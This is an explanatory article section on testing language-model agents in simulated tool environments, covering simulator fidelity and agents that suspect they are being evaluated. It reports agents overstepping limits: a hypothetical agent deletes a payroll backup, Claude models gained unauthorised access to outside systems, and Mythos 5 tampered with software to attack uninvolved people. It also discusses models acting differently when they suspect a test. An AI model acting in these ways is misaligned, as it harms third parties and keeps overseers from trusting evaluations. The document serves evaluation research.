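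The argument for using simulators to show that a policy is *safe* is much weaker. It requires real failures to compare with the simulated ones, and real examples are hardest to get for the most dangerous failures. If engineers can't stage a hazard safely, even with dummies and at low speed, they can reduce the harm it could do, such as by limiting a robot arm's speed and force near people with a separate mechanism that doesn't depend on the learned policy.

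## Testing language-model agents in simulated environments

Companies now let language-model agents read email, change databases and run commands on servers. Testing these agents on live systems is risky because mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, have real effects. The agents' environment consists of software and the people who use it, so most of their observations are text, such as a file listing or an error message. A language model can generate such text and can therefore act as the learned simulator.

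A language model is trained on many manuals, programs and records of commands with their output, so it can often imitate a tool it wasn't specifically trained to imitate. Given a description of the tool and the exchange so far, it produces the next result the way a video world model produces the next frame. The commands are never executed, so destructive ones do no damage.

### One exchange, step by step

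Suppose engineers want to know whether an agent is careful with other people's data.

1. They write a scenario in which a company's server is full and a user asks the agent to free some space. They also describe a tool for listing and deleting files, but no server exists.
2. The agent asks for a listing of the shared folder.
3. The simulating model invents a plausible one, with some old logs, a training video and a 40 GB folder called "payroll backup".
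4. The agent deletes the payroll folder, and the simulating model replies that the command succeeded.
5. A judge, usually another language model, reads the record and scores the agent's conduct. It should give a bad score here, because the agent deleted a backup without finding out whether anybody needed it.

ToolEmu introduced this way of testing agents in 2023. It also checked how many of the simulated failures were realistic, since an unrealistic failure is a false alarm. But, as with robot simulators, this check doesn't show how many real failures the simulation misses.

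Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. An *auditor* model receives a short written instruction and runs the test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the tested model's system prompt, send messages as the user, create tools and make up their results, and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

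Because the auditor adapts to the target and searches for misbehavior, it will probably find more of it than ordinary users would. The share of bad transcripts is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves in normal use.

### How faithfully language models imitate software

A software simulator is easier to check than a robot simulator because one can run the real program and compare. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as one that manages a mutual fund. For each call, a language model received all the stored data and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply an agent would see and every change to the data. This task is easier than the auditor's job in Petri, where the simulating model has to keep track of an invented system through a long conversation.

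They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. When a call changed nothing, every model got the stored data right at least 97 per cent of the time. When the data had to change, accuracy fell steeply. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Changes to the stored data | Reply exactly right | Stored data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None, including failed calls | 84% | 100% |
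| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

In the third row, the model must have given the right reply and the wrong data in at least 68 per cent of cases, because 76.5 − 8.5 = 68. An agent would not notice the mistake unless it looked at the data again, and might still miss it then.

A prediction counts as wrong if even one field is wrong, and some fields depend on things the model can't always work out, such as the time when the program ran. So the table exaggerates how often a simulated result would mislead an agent. The problem doesn't seem to require a huge model, because a 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task predicted the stored data better than all seven.

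*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a looser standard for comparing simulated tool results with real ones. Facts must match exactly, but live figures may vary within reason. The judge also checks whether a result is consistent with earlier ones, and whether the simulator returns an empty result or an error when the real tool would.

Simulated tools seem to reproduce errors poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) started real and simulated tools from the same state and compared their responses. A baseline simulator gave generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. Simulators written as code, like the earlier programs that agents wrote for games, scored about three times as high as the baseline on two measures of textual similarity. A program also stores its state in variables, so a deletion isn't lost when the conversation gets long.

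Language models do not always write faithful substitutes for real software components. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) studied the substitutes that programmers use when they test one part of a program alone. For Java code, language models chose which components to replace with an average precision of 95 per cent. For *stubs*, which fix what the substitute returns when the program calls it, precision was only 64 per cent, even by the more lenient of the paper's measures. As the title suggests, a test can run without errors even when the substitute behaves differently from the real component.

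*SWE-World* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It uses a simulation in place of the real software that coding agents normally practise on. In one example, an agent ran a script to reproduce a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The simulated output matched the real output almost line by line, including the error message. But this was a selected example, and it compares only visible output, which *EnvSimBench* found to be the easier part to simulate.

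One way to test a simulated website is to see whether a language model can tell it from a real one. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score based on this test, and also warns that an agent may be able to complete a task in a simulator that behaves quite differently from the real system. For example, a simulated page could look convincing even if its "cancel order" button doesn't cancel the order.

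Simulated users have a similar weakness. *TellOnce* (2026) compared them with five AI researchers who had been correcting coding agents. The simulator stayed silent at 94 per cent of the 433 moments when the researchers had made no correction, and it was also good at recognising when they had made one. But it identified the preference behind the correction in only 67 per cent of cases. For example, a simulated user might object to a deletion, as a real one would, but complain about the file format when the real user cared about the missing backup.

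### Whether an agent looks safer or more dangerous

Each kind of error can distort the verdict on the payroll agent.

| Simulation error | Example | Likely effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A result contradicts an earlier one | The folder was a duplicate in the first listing, but turns out to be the only copy after the agent deletes it | More dangerous, because the judge blames the agent for a loss it had no way to foresee |
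| A result contradicts an earlier one | The deleted folder is back in the next listing | Safer, because the damage seems to have disappeared |
| A tool is too obliging | The agent deletes a folder that a real server would have protected | More dangerous, if the question is how much harm would really occur |
| A tool is too obliging | A real server would have refused, and the agent would have looked for a way around the refusal | Safer, because the simulation never creates the temptation |
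| A side effect is missing | Deleting the folder would also have stopped that night's salary payments | Safer, because the harm is not in the record |

Missing side effects are the most worrying errors for a safety test, because they nearly always make the agent look safer than it is. *EnvSimBench* suggests that they may be common, since the models it tested did worst when one call had to change several things at once. A judge who relies only on the record will miss the danger, though one who knows how such systems work may still recognise it.

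Results are harder to interpret when a simulated tool allows actions that the real one would block. If the agent tried to delete a protected folder, it was willing to do so, whether or not the real server would have stopped it. The attempt counts against the agent in a test of its intentions, but much less in an estimate of the damage it would cause. Engineers therefore need to decide which they are measuring before they treat such a case as a false alarm.

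### When the agent suspects a test

An agent can also infer from what it observes that a system isn't real. Suppose contradictory results appear in 20 per cent of simulated sessions and 1 per cent of real ones. An agent that initially puts the chance that it is in a test at 10 per cent should multiply the odds by 20 when it sees a contradiction, which raises the probability to 69 per cent. A single mistake may therefore be enough to reveal the test, even if the simulator is right about nearly everything else.

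Suspicion of being tested is now very common in at least some evaluations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes this as the model considering *whether* it was being evaluated, which is weaker than concluding that it was. The news report doesn't specify whether the test used simulated tools or what made the model suspicious, so the figure is not evidence that simulation errors gave the test away.

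The important question for safety is whether the suspicion changes what the agent does. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they were told about a monitor, but they may not have acted differently. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 come closer to answering the question. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 per cent. As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

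An agent that suspects a test may behave better, which would make it look safer than it is, or it may behave worse because it reasons that nobody can get hurt. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

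Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since an agent that can mistake real people for simulated ones may make the same mistake after release. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

### Making the simulation more realistic

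Anthropic has tried giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool sets and code, so that it has less to invent. The realism score is how often a language model judging transcripts mistakes the simulated one for the real one. Perfect imitation would score 50 per cent if the judge has to choose between two transcripts. Anthropic reports that the score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent with these materials, in scenarios about *reward hacking*, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work.

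The improvement is large, but the judge could still usually pick out the simulation. Real materials also helped less when the scenario was implausible or the stakes were very high. For example, accurate error codes won't make it believable that a new employee happened to leave evidence of a fraud in the first file the agent opens.

In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's turns for realism, and developers rewrote some of the scenarios by hand. Anthropic expected these changes to reduce the target's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, but had no firm evidence of how large the effect was.

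UK AISI simulates an AI company's internal work to see how models behave when they help with safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. It includes analysing whether models can tell the test from real use. In later tests on several Claude models, UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behaviour.

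A more realistic simulation may therefore lower an agent's suspicion without removing it. The added realism is still worthwhile because it also reduces the errors in the table, which would distort the results even if the agent suspected nothing.

### Running real software in isolation

The main alternative is to give the agent real software on an isolated computer. Error codes, permissions and side effects on that computer are then correct without anyone having to predict them. Anthropic moved partly in this direction for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on that model's assessment, the auditor could use a real Linux desktop and real coding tools, and some sessions contained copies of Anthropic's own code. The agent can also run inside its normal coding software while a language model still supplies the user's messages and the tool results.

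Isolation takes more work to set up, and the developer still has to simulate some things. An isolated mail server works like a real one, but somebody has to invent the mail and the people who answer it.

A test environment that runs an agent's commands on real computers can expose outside systems to harm if it is misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, so the results of their commands were real. This can't happen when a language model invents every result, because the agent's commands produce only text.

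UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident, in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments.

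For most software, engineers can combine the two approaches. They can use a language model to try thousands of scenarios cheaply, then rerun a random sample on an isolated copy of the software and correct the failure rate with the paired method that works for robots. Resetting a virtual computer takes much less work than putting a robot's objects back, so they can run many more pairs. Where no isolated copy is possible, as with another company's payment system, engineers can require a person to approve any action the agent can't undo.
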